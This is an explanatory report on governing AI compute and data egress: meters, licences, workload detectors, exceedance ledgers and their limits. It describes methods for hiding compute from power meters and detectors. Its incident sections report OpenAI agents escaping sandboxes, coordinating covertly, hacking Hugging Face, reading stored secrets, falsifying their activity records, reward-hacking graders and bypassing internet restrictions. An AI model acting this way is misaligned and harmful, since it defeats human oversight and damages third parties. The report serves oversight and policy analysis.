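Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how many hours, to bill for that use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing hardware for readiness, and puts these records among those a regulator could use now. A customer can't easily alter the records, though the cloud company could. They give an exact count of chip-hours but a less exact one of FLOP. Ten thousand hours on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip with a peak of 3.12 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second, could mean 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP at full speed or a third of that in ordinary use.

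The larger gap is in coverage, because each provider sees only its own customers and nobody bills a company for chips it owns. One proposal that Ansari cites would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A regulator would also need reliable identity checks to do this across providers.

An inspector can own the electricity meter, so the operator can't change the reading. But the inspector has to convert joules into operations, and the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured a range of 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules per operation on A100s (a picojoule is 10^−12 joules), depending mostly on the number format. Even when the format was known to be 16-bit, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

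They define β as the most hidden computation that a power reading can't rule out, as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in its declared format. If declared work takes up a fraction h of the chip's capacity, then

β(h) = the smaller of (sh + b) and γ(1 − h)

The term sh is the uncertainty about how much energy the declared work needed, and b is the uncertainty about the chip's idle power. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free, which gives the limit γ(1 − h). The value of γ is 2 because an A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The measurements imply that s is about 2.14 and b about 0.26. With these values, sh + b equals γ(1 − h) at h = 0.42, where β reaches its maximum of 1.16. In the worst case, a chip that spends 42 percent of its time on declared work could also do more hidden operations than the number of declared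 operations it could do in the whole period.

That figure assumes the worst value of every input at once, which may be impossible in practice. But the team also built a working program that hid 41% of a chip's capacity from the meter. If the same fraction could be hidden on many chips running together, which the team didn't test, about 250 A100s could hide 10^24 operations in a year.

The bound falls as low as 0.059 if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, reruns the declared work on separate hardware, and assumes that any hidden work resembles the language-model computations the team measured. No method of observing the clock is ready for use, and without one β stays at about 1 even after rerunning. The assumption about hidden work is more reasonable, since the lowest-energy operations, used to calculate the 1.16 figure, compute nothing useful, and realistic ones need about five times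 the energy. Adding only that assumption to the formula lowers β to about 0.40, which is still far too loose for a budget.

### Counters and licences inside the chip

Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that record its operations, according to Ansari. Engineers use them for debugging and read them through firmware, the chip's built-in software. The counters would suit a cloud company that wants to cooperate, but an owner who controls the firmware could falsify the readings.

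Designs for less willing owners have been proposed but not built. In one, a separate processor in a sealed case monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. It would be easier to protect than a scattered design, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute (2025)* instead proposes thousands of small security blocks spread through the chip. Ansari puts each block at under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 4 × 10^8, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. He cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Chips sold before then would keep working without metering.

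A metered licence uses such a counter to enforce a compute allowance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development (2025)* describes a system made up of a licence, a meter, and a means of throttling the chip. The issuer signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and when it runs out, the chip slows or stops until a new licence arrives. Part of the idea has a commercial precedent, since Intel already sells licences that unlock certain functions on its chips.

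The meter could count clock cycles or joules instead of FLOP. Cycles give an upper limit on the work done, while joules bring back the exchange-rate problem.

An issuer of licences for single chips has to limit the total compute they allow, as well as the amount each one allows. Suppose each licence allows an A100 10^21 FLOP, enough for 37 days at full speed. A thousand of these chips could perform 10^24 FLOP between them before any had to renew.

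### If 5 percent of the chips are missing

Take a country with 1.12 million AI chips, the number Epoch attributes to China, and suppose that all of them are A100s running at half their peak speed. If a share q of the N chips is unregistered and each performs r FLOP/s, the time they need to reach a threshold T is

t = T / (qNr)

If q is 5 percent, 56,000 chips are missing from the registry. Together they perform 8.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s and reach 10^24 FLOP in about 32 hours.

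| Share unregistered | Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56,000 | 32 hours |
| 1% | 11,200 | 6.6 days |
| 0.1% | 1,120 | 66 days |
| 0.02% | 224 | 331 days |

Newer chips would be faster. The 56,000 chips would take five hours at the H100 speed that Scher and colleagues assume for their small clusters.

These times assume that the chips can work together efficiently. Hiding 56,000 of them in one building would be hard. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s. Detection is much less reliable for smaller sites, and one with the 1,120 chips in the third row would be well below that size.

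Missing the same 5 percent of chips would hardly matter to a budget for the country's total use. If those chips are used as heavily as the others, the regulator misses 5 percent of use, which a 10 percent margin more than covers. But no percentage margin protects a ban on single large runs, because the danger depends on the number of missing chips, not their share of the total. To keep 10^24 FLOP out of reach for a year, the registry in this example could miss only about 200 of the 1.12 million chips.

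### One link against many machines

Egress is easier to count than compute because a well-designed site sends all its data through one link. The operator knows where the link is and, because it owns the weights, wants the count to be right.

Computation happens inside each chip and passes through no common point where it could all be measured. A regulator therefore has to find every site and then rely on measurements from owners who may be breaking the rules. It can never be certain that it has found every site, so it can't confirm the condition that all use is measured.

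The supply chain is the closest thing to a single link. If factories made 20.2 million chips and the registry holds 15.7 million, the regulator knows that 4.5 million are missing, but not where they are. This check also doesn't show what any of the chips are used for.

### Telling training from inference

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty restricts training but allows most inference, so its inspectors would have to tell the two apart. One way is to use the traffic between chips, since slow links between pods obstruct the exchange of gradients in training but still let out the text from inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives pods of 128 chips as an example.

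Each pod could still train a model alone. At half their peak speed, 128 A100s would need about 19 months to reach 10^24 FLOP, but 58 days to reach 10^23, the draft treaty's limit for post-training. Slow links between pods therefore restrict the training of large new models much more than the post-training of existing ones.

Inspectors could also recognise training from its physical effects. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on labelled runs using nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They then tested it against disguises that weren't in its training data. An operator could falsify such readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current with a probe clamped around the power cable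 of an Nvidia H200.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also measured current, but to check whether a chip was doing the work its operator had declared. An inspector records the declared work, and a detector flags anything that looks different. The method needs no examples of AI training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm of training, about one cycle a second, in the simulated power use of a whole data centre.

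| Study | Test | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% correct | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of one chip, scored on unseen AI models | 97% correct | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings of one chip | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | At least 99.9% flagged |
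| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre, five-minute windows | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of windows, but 87% of runs over a day |

Kimpson's figures are the best in the table, but they come from one small model on one chip, and the tests didn't include an operator adjusting a disguise to beat the detector. The method also depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left a permitted activity out of the recordings, the alarm was on almost constantly during that activity, which an inspector would notice. But an operator who tampers with the recordings can make the detector miss training without setting off any alarm, so the inspector has to control how the recordings are made.

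False alarms limit all these methods at scale. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mislabels about 3 percent of other work as training. If it checked 10,000 chips every 30 seconds and none was training, it would raise about 880,000 false alarms a day. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the same rate on 10,000 chips would mean about 27,000 a day. The data-centre method monitors one signal instead of 10,000, and its result over a day had a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm. But it needs testing on a real site, and other loads with a similar rhythm can also trigger it.

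Even an imperfect detector increases the time or compute that cheating takes. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The strongest disguise against the data-centre method needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result in small-scale training. At those rates, a run that would normally take 10^24 FLOP would take between 1.9 × 10^24 and 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

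Further training of an existing model is harder to identify. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded several kinds of fine-tuning and labelled them all as training, so their classifier can't distinguish fine-tuning from training a new model. An inspector needs to know which weights a run started from to tell which of the draft treaty's two limits applies, and physical signals don't provide that.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

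The operator could instead declare every job, including its code, data and starting weights. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of these jobs, as in inference verification, but here the aim is to account for the chips' time.

Ten thousand A100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At peak speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 0.9 million of them. To rule out a run of that size, inspectors have to confirm what the chips were doing for at least 6.3 million chip-hours, or 88 percent of the total. Idle time counts against the operator unless there is a way to prove that the chips were idle.

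Sampling reduces the number of declared chip-hours that must be rerun. If 5 percent of them are false, a random sample of 90 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one false hour. The chance of detection is that high only if rerunning a false record always exposes it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists how to test for code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved research problem. Rerunning also can't reveal chips that the operator never declared.

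### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

The most informative evidence about how compute was used is also the evidence a rival would most want to steal. Baker and colleagues accept this objection to verification and warn that unrestrained verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

One way to limit what metering reveals is to collect less data. Rahman and Tajdari point out that their readings contain no weights, training data or code. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered the structure of neural networks, and even their weights, from physical signals. A slow meter on a whole building should reveal much less than a fast probe on one chip, and the data-centre method needs only two readings a second. A remote location check can likewise show roughly where a chip is without giving an address.

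Rerunning is harder to defend on these grounds because it needs the actual model. One proposed answer is a small data centre that both sides have secured, so that neither can take anything out of it. Another is confidential computing, in which the hardware runs only code that both sides have approved and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. Some Nvidia chips already support this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a state, and calls shared trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

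Baker and colleagues would also protect smaller users, including universities and most companies, by monitoring only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. With a threshold as low as 10^24 FLOP, however, this rule would miss some projects that reach the threshold, since the 224 chips in the last row of the earlier table could do so within a year.

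## Recording and answering exceedances

The simplest egress cap closes the link at a fixed total, such as 68 GB, so usage can't exceed it and there is little to record. An operator who wants warnings also needs to set a lower allowance.

The laboratory of 1,000 people sends out 36 GB on an average working day under a hard cap of 68 GB. Suppose its daily totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 GB. If the operator sets the allowance at 50 GB, legitimate traffic exceeds it on about 1 percent of days, or two or three times in 250 working days. One Tuesday the counter reads 52 GB, which is over the allowance but under the hard cap.

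### From the reading to the ledger

The ledger entry starts with the reading, the date, the site and the allowance. In this case, the exceedance is 2 GB, or 4 percent. The US discharge permit system records exceedances without requiring anyone to decide whether a case is worth opening. Permit holders measure and report their own discharges, and any reported value above the limit generates a violation, according to EPA's *Effluent Exceedance Violations on the NPDES Noncompliance Report (NNCR)* (2024). A database then calculates how far the value was over the limit. The database contains errors, including an exceedance of 2,147,483,650 percent, and the agency's report prints "Limit Violation" in place of such figures.

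An egress ledger should also count a day without a reading as an exceedance, because a gap in the counter's record could hide a theft. Otherwise, switching off the meter becomes the easiest way to avoid an exceedance. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, has banks compare each day's trading result with a loss that their risk model predicts they will exceed on only one day in 100. If either number is missing, the Committee's *Internal models approach* counts the day as an exceedance. Discharge permits are less strict. EPA's *Glossary of Terms* defines a monthly average as the sum of the measured daily discharges divided by the number of days with measurements, so a bad day that nobody measures drops out of the average. Failing to report can still be a violation in itself under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018).

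Banks also calculate their daily result in two ways, count the exceedances under each, and use the higher count. A site with two egress counters could do the same.

The security team now has to explain the 52 GB, just as banks have to document an explanation for every exceedance. It can start by comparing the counter with the log of approved transfers. If one research group sent out an unusually large set of results, the log will account for all 52 GB, and the team can record the cause and close the entry. But if the log accounts for only 45 GB, 7 GB left without a record. In the earlier example, a thief needed 125 GB to take a compressed 2 TB model, so 7 GB is 5.6 percent of that amount.

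### Fixed and rolling windows

A daily total also depends on when the day begins. If the counter resets at midnight, a daily cap of B allows nearly 2B to leave around that time, half just before midnight and half just after. The laboratory's link can carry 68 GB in eight hours. A thief who took over the whole link at 4 p.m. could send 68 GB by midnight and another 68 GB by 8 a.m. Those 136 GB are enough for the whole model, but neither day's total exceeds the cap.

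A rolling window applies the cap to every 24-hour period, whenever it starts. The counter keeps a total for each of the last 1,440 minutes, replaces the oldest with the newest every minute, and closes the link when the sum reaches B. The same thief would have to stop at midnight and wait until 4 p.m. the next day. Sending 125 GB would take about 31 hours instead of 15.

Engineers often use a token bucket instead, which needs less memory. (Its tokens are permits to send data, and have nothing to do with the tokens a language model writes.) The bucket holds at most b tokens and refills at a rate r, and each byte sent uses up one token. At the start of any period of length t the bucket holds no more than b, and it gains no more than rt during the period, so the most that can leave is

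b + rt

If the operator sets b to a full day's cap and r to the same cap per day, twice that cap can leave in 24 hours, as with the fixed window. To keep every 24-hour period within 68 GB, b + 24r has to be at most 68, with r in GB an hour. The laboratory also needs to send its usual 36 GB in an eight-hour working day, so b + 8r has to be at least 36. Setting b to 20 GB and r to 2 GB an hour just meets both conditions, but it lowers the long-run maximum to 48 GB a day, the rate at which the bucket refills.

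Longer windows give users more freedom, and for some harms they add no risk. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that a worker's dose average no more than 2 rem a year over five years, with no single year above 5 rem. If cancer risk is proportional to total dose, a worker who receives 5 rem in the first year and 1.25 rem in each of the next four runs the same risk as one who receives 2 rem every year.

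A five-year average would be useless against theft. A thief who took 125 GB in one day would raise the laboratory's five-year average by less than 0.07 GB a day, a thousandth of the cap. Short windows can miss a small leak repeated every day, because it never stands out in any of them. An operator therefore needs windows of more than one length. Three other fields have worked out how to combine windows or how to count repeated exceedances.

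### Error budgets in software operations

Companies that run online services often set a target such as 99.9 percent of requests answered correctly over 30 days. The remaining 0.1 percent is the error budget. The burn rate is how fast a service uses up that budget, relative to the speed that would exhaust it at the end of the period. At a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts 30 days, and at a burn rate of 10 it lasts 3 days.

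Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter for engineers on service-level objectives (targets for a service's performance), explains why a single alarm threshold works badly. An alarm that sounds whenever errors pass 0.1 percent over ten minutes could go off 144 times a day for a service that still meets its target. An alarm set at a burn rate of 36 over one hour, meaning errors use up the error budget 36 times faster than the target allows, is much quieter. But a steady burn rate of 35 never triggers it, even though that rate uses up the month's budget in 20.5 hours.

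Google recommends several alarms at once, with a different response to each.

| Share of the 30-day budget used | Within | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | Page an engineer immediately |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | Page an engineer immediately |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | Open a ticket for the next working day |

Each alarm also checks a shorter window, one twelfth as long, to confirm that the problem is still going on. The one-hour alarm then stops within about five minutes of the errors ending, instead of continuing for an hour.

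These numbers don't transfer directly to an egress cap. At 68 GB a day, the laboratory's 30-day total is 2,040 GB, and 2 percent of that is 41 GB. The link carries at most 8.5 GB an hour, so the one-hour alarm could never go off. Google warns of the same problem for services with a target of only 90 percent, where a complete outage uses 1.4 percent of the budget in an hour.

Treating the 125 GB as the budget and counting only unlogged bytes against it works better. Staff would get a page for 2.5 GB of unlogged traffic in an hour or 6.25 GB in six hours, and a ticket for 12.5 GB in three days. If the 7 GB missing from Tuesday's log all left in one afternoon, staff would get a page. The three alarms still miss a theft that takes longer than about 30 days, so a budget that has to last a year also needs a slower alarm, such as 31 GB in 90 days. None of these alarms catches data hidden inside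 answers that the log records as genuine.

For a very small budget, an alarm comes too late to help. A service with a 99.999 percent availability target uses up its monthly error budget in 26 seconds of complete outage, and Google advises designing the system so that such an outage is very unlikely. Similarly, the laboratory's link could carry a 100-megabyte adapter in about 42 seconds.

### Exceedances over 250 trading days

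Bank supervisors expect some exceedances even from a perfect risk model, so they have to decide how many are too many. Over 250 trading days, a model that is right 99 percent of the time should produce 2.5 exceedances on average. The Basel Committee's rules sort banks into three zones by how many exceedances they have.

| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 |
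| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70, rising to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

The multiplier scales the capital the bank must hold against trading losses. In the red zone it rises automatically, and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* derives the zones from the binomial distribution. Amber starts at the lowest number of exceedances for which an accurate model would have that many or fewer at least 95 percent of the time. Red starts where that probability reaches 99.99 percent. There are three zones because no single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceedances, they would reject 10.8 percent of accurate models and accept 12.8 percent of models that are right only 97 percent of the time. With a cut-off of seven, they would reject only 1.4 percent of accurate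 models but accept 37.5 percent of those inaccurate models.

The committee set the penalties to offset the model's error. Five exceedances in 250 days suggest a model that covers 98 percent of days, and the higher multiplier should bring the bank roughly back to the 99 percent standard. An egress scheme could tighten its cap in the same proportions. A fifth exceedance in a year would lower the laboratory's 68 GB cap to 60 GB, and a tenth would lower it to 51 GB. This would work better for a careless laboratory than against an intruder, who may need only a single week to succeed.

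### Paired limits in discharge permits

Water regulators often set a short-term and a longer-term limit for the same pipe, such as a daily maximum and a monthly average. Sewage works usually have weekly and monthly limits. EPA's *Technology-Based Effluent Limitations* (2010) gives the standard for suspended solids as 45 milligrams per litre averaged over seven days and 30 averaged over 30 days. A plant can therefore average between 30 and 45 for a week if lower discharges in the rest of the month keep the 30-day average within its limit.

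The agency recommends applying these limits to calendar weeks and months, which are fixed windows. A sewage works could therefore exceed 30 for the last two weeks of April and the first two of May and still average 30 in each month. The weekly limit caps those weeks at 45, so the worst 30 days would average about one and a half times the monthly limit. Without the weekly limit, they could average twice the monthly limit.

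EPA uses two tests for repeated exceedances over six months. The first is met by exceedances in two or more months of at least 40 percent for pollutants such as nutrients and solids, or at least 20 percent for most toxic metals and organic chemicals. The second is met by exceedances of any size in four or more months. Meeting either test puts breaches of a monthly average in the more serious of two categories, but breaches of a daily maximum stay in the less serious one unless an official decides otherwise. Any breach of a limit set by an enforcement order counts as serious, even a single breach of 8 percent.

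In an egress ledger, a large daily exceedance should be classified as at least as serious as a high monthly average, because a thief can take all of a model's weights in one day. Ranking monthly averages above daily peaks makes sense for a pollutant that builds up in a lake.

### A simulated year of egress readings

The laboratory can test such rules on simulated data before it relies on them. To simulate a year, it draws 250 independent daily totals from the bell curve described above, with a mean of 36 GB, and adds a steady leak to each. It then counts how often each rule raises an alarm. The next table gives the results over many such years. Leaks of 1.6, 2.7 and 4.1 GB a day raise the chance of passing 50 GB on any one day from 1 percent to 2, 3 and 5 percent, so the Basel Committee's probabilities apply directly to the daily counts. The last row uses a monthly average, with an allowance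 of 39 GB and 21 working days in each month.

| Rule for starting an investigation | False alarm in a year with no leak | Misses 0.5 GB a day | Misses 1.6 GB a day | Misses 2.7 GB a day | Misses 4.1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 daily exceedances in the year | 45.7% | 40% | 12.2% | 1.9% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 80% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 96% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 99.9% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |
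| 1 month averaging above 39 GB | 11% | 73% | 16% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

A leak of 0.5 GB a day adds up to 125 GB over the 250 days, just enough to steal the model. If the cut-off is five daily exceedances, the laboratory would miss this leak in four years out of five. It would also miss 44 percent of leaks of 1.6 GB a day, even though each adds up to 400 GB, more than three times what the thief needs. Lowering the cut-off to three catches most of the larger leaks, but nearly half of all years without a leak would then lead to an investigation.

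The monthly average gives about as many false alarms as the cut-off at five and misses far fewer leaks. It uses the size of every reading, while a daily count records only whether each reading was above 50 GB and so treats a day at 49 GB the same as a day at 20 GB. But EPA's test, which looks for any excess in four months out of six, would miss too many leaks here. A leak of 2.7 GB a day pushes about 39 percent of months over the allowance, and only about one half-year in six would have four or more such months.

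Even if counting exceedances detects a leak, it may do so too late. A thief taking 2.7 GB a day has the whole model after 47 working days, but the count may take most of the year to reach five.

The simulation also overstates how well every rule works, because it assumes that honest traffic has a known and steady average. If staff use grew by 1.4 percent, the readings would look the same as a leak of 0.5 GB a day. Real projects last for weeks, so busy days come in runs, and monthly averages vary more than the simulation allows. Counting bytes is a poor way to find a leak this slow. Protection has to come from a smaller usable share, or from comparing what left with a reliable log.

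### Carrying over and paying back

On most days the laboratory uses only about half its cap and might reasonably ask to save the rest. If a harm depends only on the total sent, saving is harmless because it delays transfers without increasing that total. The strictest egress cap in the earlier example, 0.34 GB a day, still limits this kind of harm when saving is allowed, because a thief who saved a whole year's allowance would have no more than 125 GB.

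The looser cap of 42 GB a day, by contrast, relies on staff stopping a total takeover within three days. If nobody sends anything on Saturday and Sunday and the operator carries the unused 84 GB forward, Monday's allowance is 126 GB, enough for a thief to take the model in one day. A token bucket avoids this by discarding unused allowance above b.

A company could put its saved compute into one very large run, as it could with traded permits. If it used 6 × 10^26 FLOP of a yearly budget of 10^27, it could use 1.4 × 10^27 the next year, so carry-over also needs a per-run threshold.

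Borrowing means using more now and less later. Suppose the same company overshoots by 10 percent and does 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. If the budget exists to slow the field down, the company can offset the excess by leaving its chips idle for about 37 days of the following year. The delayed training makes up for the early training, and by the end of that year the company's total is what it would have been without the overshoot. This doesn't work if the extra computation completed a model that the limit was meant to prevent, because idling the chips doesn't make a finished model less capable.

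Cutting egress to zero for a month after model weights are stolen may prevent a second theft, but the thief keeps the copy. A ledger that offsets exceedances against periods of low egress would show the laboratory back within its budget while someone else was running its model. For egress, the ledger should keep every exceedance on record, however low later egress is.

### Who finds out, and when

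Today a company's own security staff would be the first to learn of an egress exceedance. The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues pairs its hardware cap with monitoring and incident response inside the organisation. The main AI laws don't require a company to report an egress exceedance as such. Their reporting duties apply only to incidents, and the laws differ on what counts as one.

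The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's voluntary code of practice gives them five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. However, it counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, which may not become clear for months. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline when it takes effect in January 2027.

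The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would send information about compute further. Its technical body would coordinate the monitoring of chips and training runs, and the US and China would also check compliance independently. A suspected violation could lead to sanctions or, if those failed, to action by other states to disrupt the project. The draft sets up a process for resolving disputes so that countries don't take such action needlessly. An accurate ledger would matter a great deal under this treaty because a faulty meter could start an international crisis.

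All three laws' deadlines depend on the company knowing that something has happened. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The company took 44 to 74 days to discover the access and another 10 to 40 to report it. Whether or not any of these laws covered the incident, a 72-hour deadline from discovery would have removed most of the reporting delay but would not have led OpenAI to discover the access sooner.

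A ledger should therefore record the dates when each exceedance happened, when staff noticed it and when they reported it. The gap between the first two dates is the response time that a cap has to allow for. Under the 42 GB cap, a thief who went unnoticed for 84 days could take the model by diverting only 3.6 percent of the traffic.

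## Where harm does not follow the measured amount

With a perfect meter and a complete ledger, a regulator still knows only how much data left a site or how many FLOP its chips performed. Limiting harm also requires the second condition for a bound, a known link from the amount to the harm, and for both AI budgets that link is weak. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 make a good test, because there are detailed accounts of what the company's AI agents did. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools as it goes.)

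### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a collection of hacking exercises to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. Some agents found they could leave messages for each other in an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. They then got onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

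About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research group that tests AI models. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, had proposed the upload cap two years earlier. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI's software scored the exercises so that they could cheat.

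An egress counter around OpenAI's site would have registered little of this. OpenAI's technical report gives the sizes of two private files that agents took, 16 MB and 731 MB, but no total for traffic. The larger file is about 1 percent of the 68 GB daily cap in the earlier example. It wouldn't have counted towards that cap anyway, because the agents downloaded it into OpenAI's network. They sent out mostly requests, credentials and attack code. The stolen data left Hugging Face, where a 731 MB download is ordinary.

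A counter closer to the agents might have worked better, because they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files through the main board, all inside OpenAI's network. Heavy use had already exposed agents once, in earlier tests. They overloaded the internal service, which went down on 4 July, and the staff who investigated found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. The alert that finally led to containment, on 19 July, came from unusual account activity.

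OpenAI now plans to use alarms based on traffic volume, among many other controls. But it says a different control, a monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning, would have caught the attack. It estimates, with hindsight, that this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The compute is harder to judge. OpenAI doesn't say how many FLOP the agents used, and METR notes that the company withheld some quantitative detail to protect its intellectual property. METR does say that the transcripts were often many millions of tokens long, which allows a rough estimate. Suppose each of the 1,200 agents processed 10 million tokens, and the model had half a trillion parameters and needed 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. The total is

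1,200 × 10^7 × 2 × 5 × 10^11 = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

A chat service of the size Bornstein and Bedi describe does that much computation in about nine minutes. Even if the true figure is ten times higher, it would be barely noticeable in a company-wide compute budget. OpenAI had also approved the tests, so their compute would have counted as permitted use.

A meter would count METR's investigation in the same units as the attack on Hugging Face. The investigation took about $400,000 worth of model use over six days and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack.

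The incident also bears on the condition that all use is measured. METR found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, though only in small tests. A meter that depends on records an agent can alter is no more reliable than an owner's own report, so the agent must not be able to alter the meter or its records.

### Eighteen questions in September

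On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run was looking for information about the author of a blog post. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web to search and no access to the live internet, but the agent found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It sent a few test questions and then 18 more, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The article gives no figure for bytes or compute. If each question was 250 bytes, the 18 came to 4.5 kilobytes, or about 0.001 percent of even the strict cap of 0.34 GB a day.

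This agent was allowed effectively no live internet traffic, so a meter that covered the route would have shown it over its limit at the first byte. A zero allowance is useful here because any traffic shows that something is wrong.

Someone still has to act on the alarm. The run failed to stop automatically, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In that time, a thief with full use of the example laboratory's link could send 21 GB, about a sixth of the 2 TB model after compression. A response this slow would still have prevented the theft of the full weights, but it was far too slow to stop 18 questions.

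OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. This amounted to a compute allowance of zero for that work, but the company imposed it because of what an agent had done, regardless of how much compute the agent had used.

Hours before announcing the training pause, OpenAI had disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had also gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes a case in which agents found information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The information was already public, but OpenAI was concerned enough to warn the agencies involved because its agents had acted without permission, which a count of bytes doesn't measure.

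### Secrets smaller than any cap

The July agents relied heavily on stolen credentials. On 19 July, agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own store of passwords and keys, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. Even at a kilobyte each, they would total less than 1 MB.

An encryption key is often 32 bytes long, so under the 0.34 GB daily cap a thief could send about 10 million keys a day, 340,000 personal records of a kilobyte each, or 85 copies of a 4 MB research program. To protect a single 32-byte key for a year with a byte cap alone, the operator would have to keep all egress below 0.7 bits a day. At that rate, a ten-bit reply like those in the Twenty Questions experiment could be sent only once every two weeks.

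The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lists many assets to protect besides weights, including research and software that would help a rival build comparable models, and the models' inputs and outputs. The draft's egress cap applies only to the weight enclaves. Models run their research experiments in the wider network outside those enclaves, so protecting the results depends on the air gap, staff vetting and secure buildings. The draft would also set different building requirements for a laboratory that fears theft of its research methods than for one worried only about weights and keys.

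A budget on outgoing data does not limit what people send in, so inputs need a different kind of protection against someone trying to corrupt a model's training data. Budgets work better for outputs, because a rival who trains on answers from another company's model usually benefits from having more of them. Limiting the number of answers per customer can therefore reduce the harm.

A defender of the egress cap can reply that it was meant for model weights, not small secrets. Weights are valuable, very large, and of little use when incomplete. A thief with a tenth of the file doesn't have a tenth of a working model, which is why the earlier formula could treat the harm as starting at a threshold. This is a good defence of the cap for its original purpose, provided that no small secret can substitute for the weights.

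Leaked encryption keys or training methods might do more harm than their size suggests. A thief who had one of the draft's encrypted drives would need only its key to read it. A rival who learned how a laboratory trains its models could train its own without the original weights. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of leading models to come increasingly from internal research, which would make research secrets more tempting to steal.

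The owner of a stolen key can replace it, but nobody can replace a medical history or a training method. Replacing a key quickly makes H, the time for which the theft matters in the egress formula, very short. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it on 20 July.

### Equal compute, unequal harm

Training compute is linked to harm only through what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what resources they have, and how well society has prepared. They therefore call compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk.

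They would use a compute threshold only as a first filter, not to decide whether a company may take a risky step. Tests of what the model can do should be the main trigger for stronger safeguards. Ideally, decisions would be based on an estimate of the risk itself, but they consider such estimates still too unreliable.

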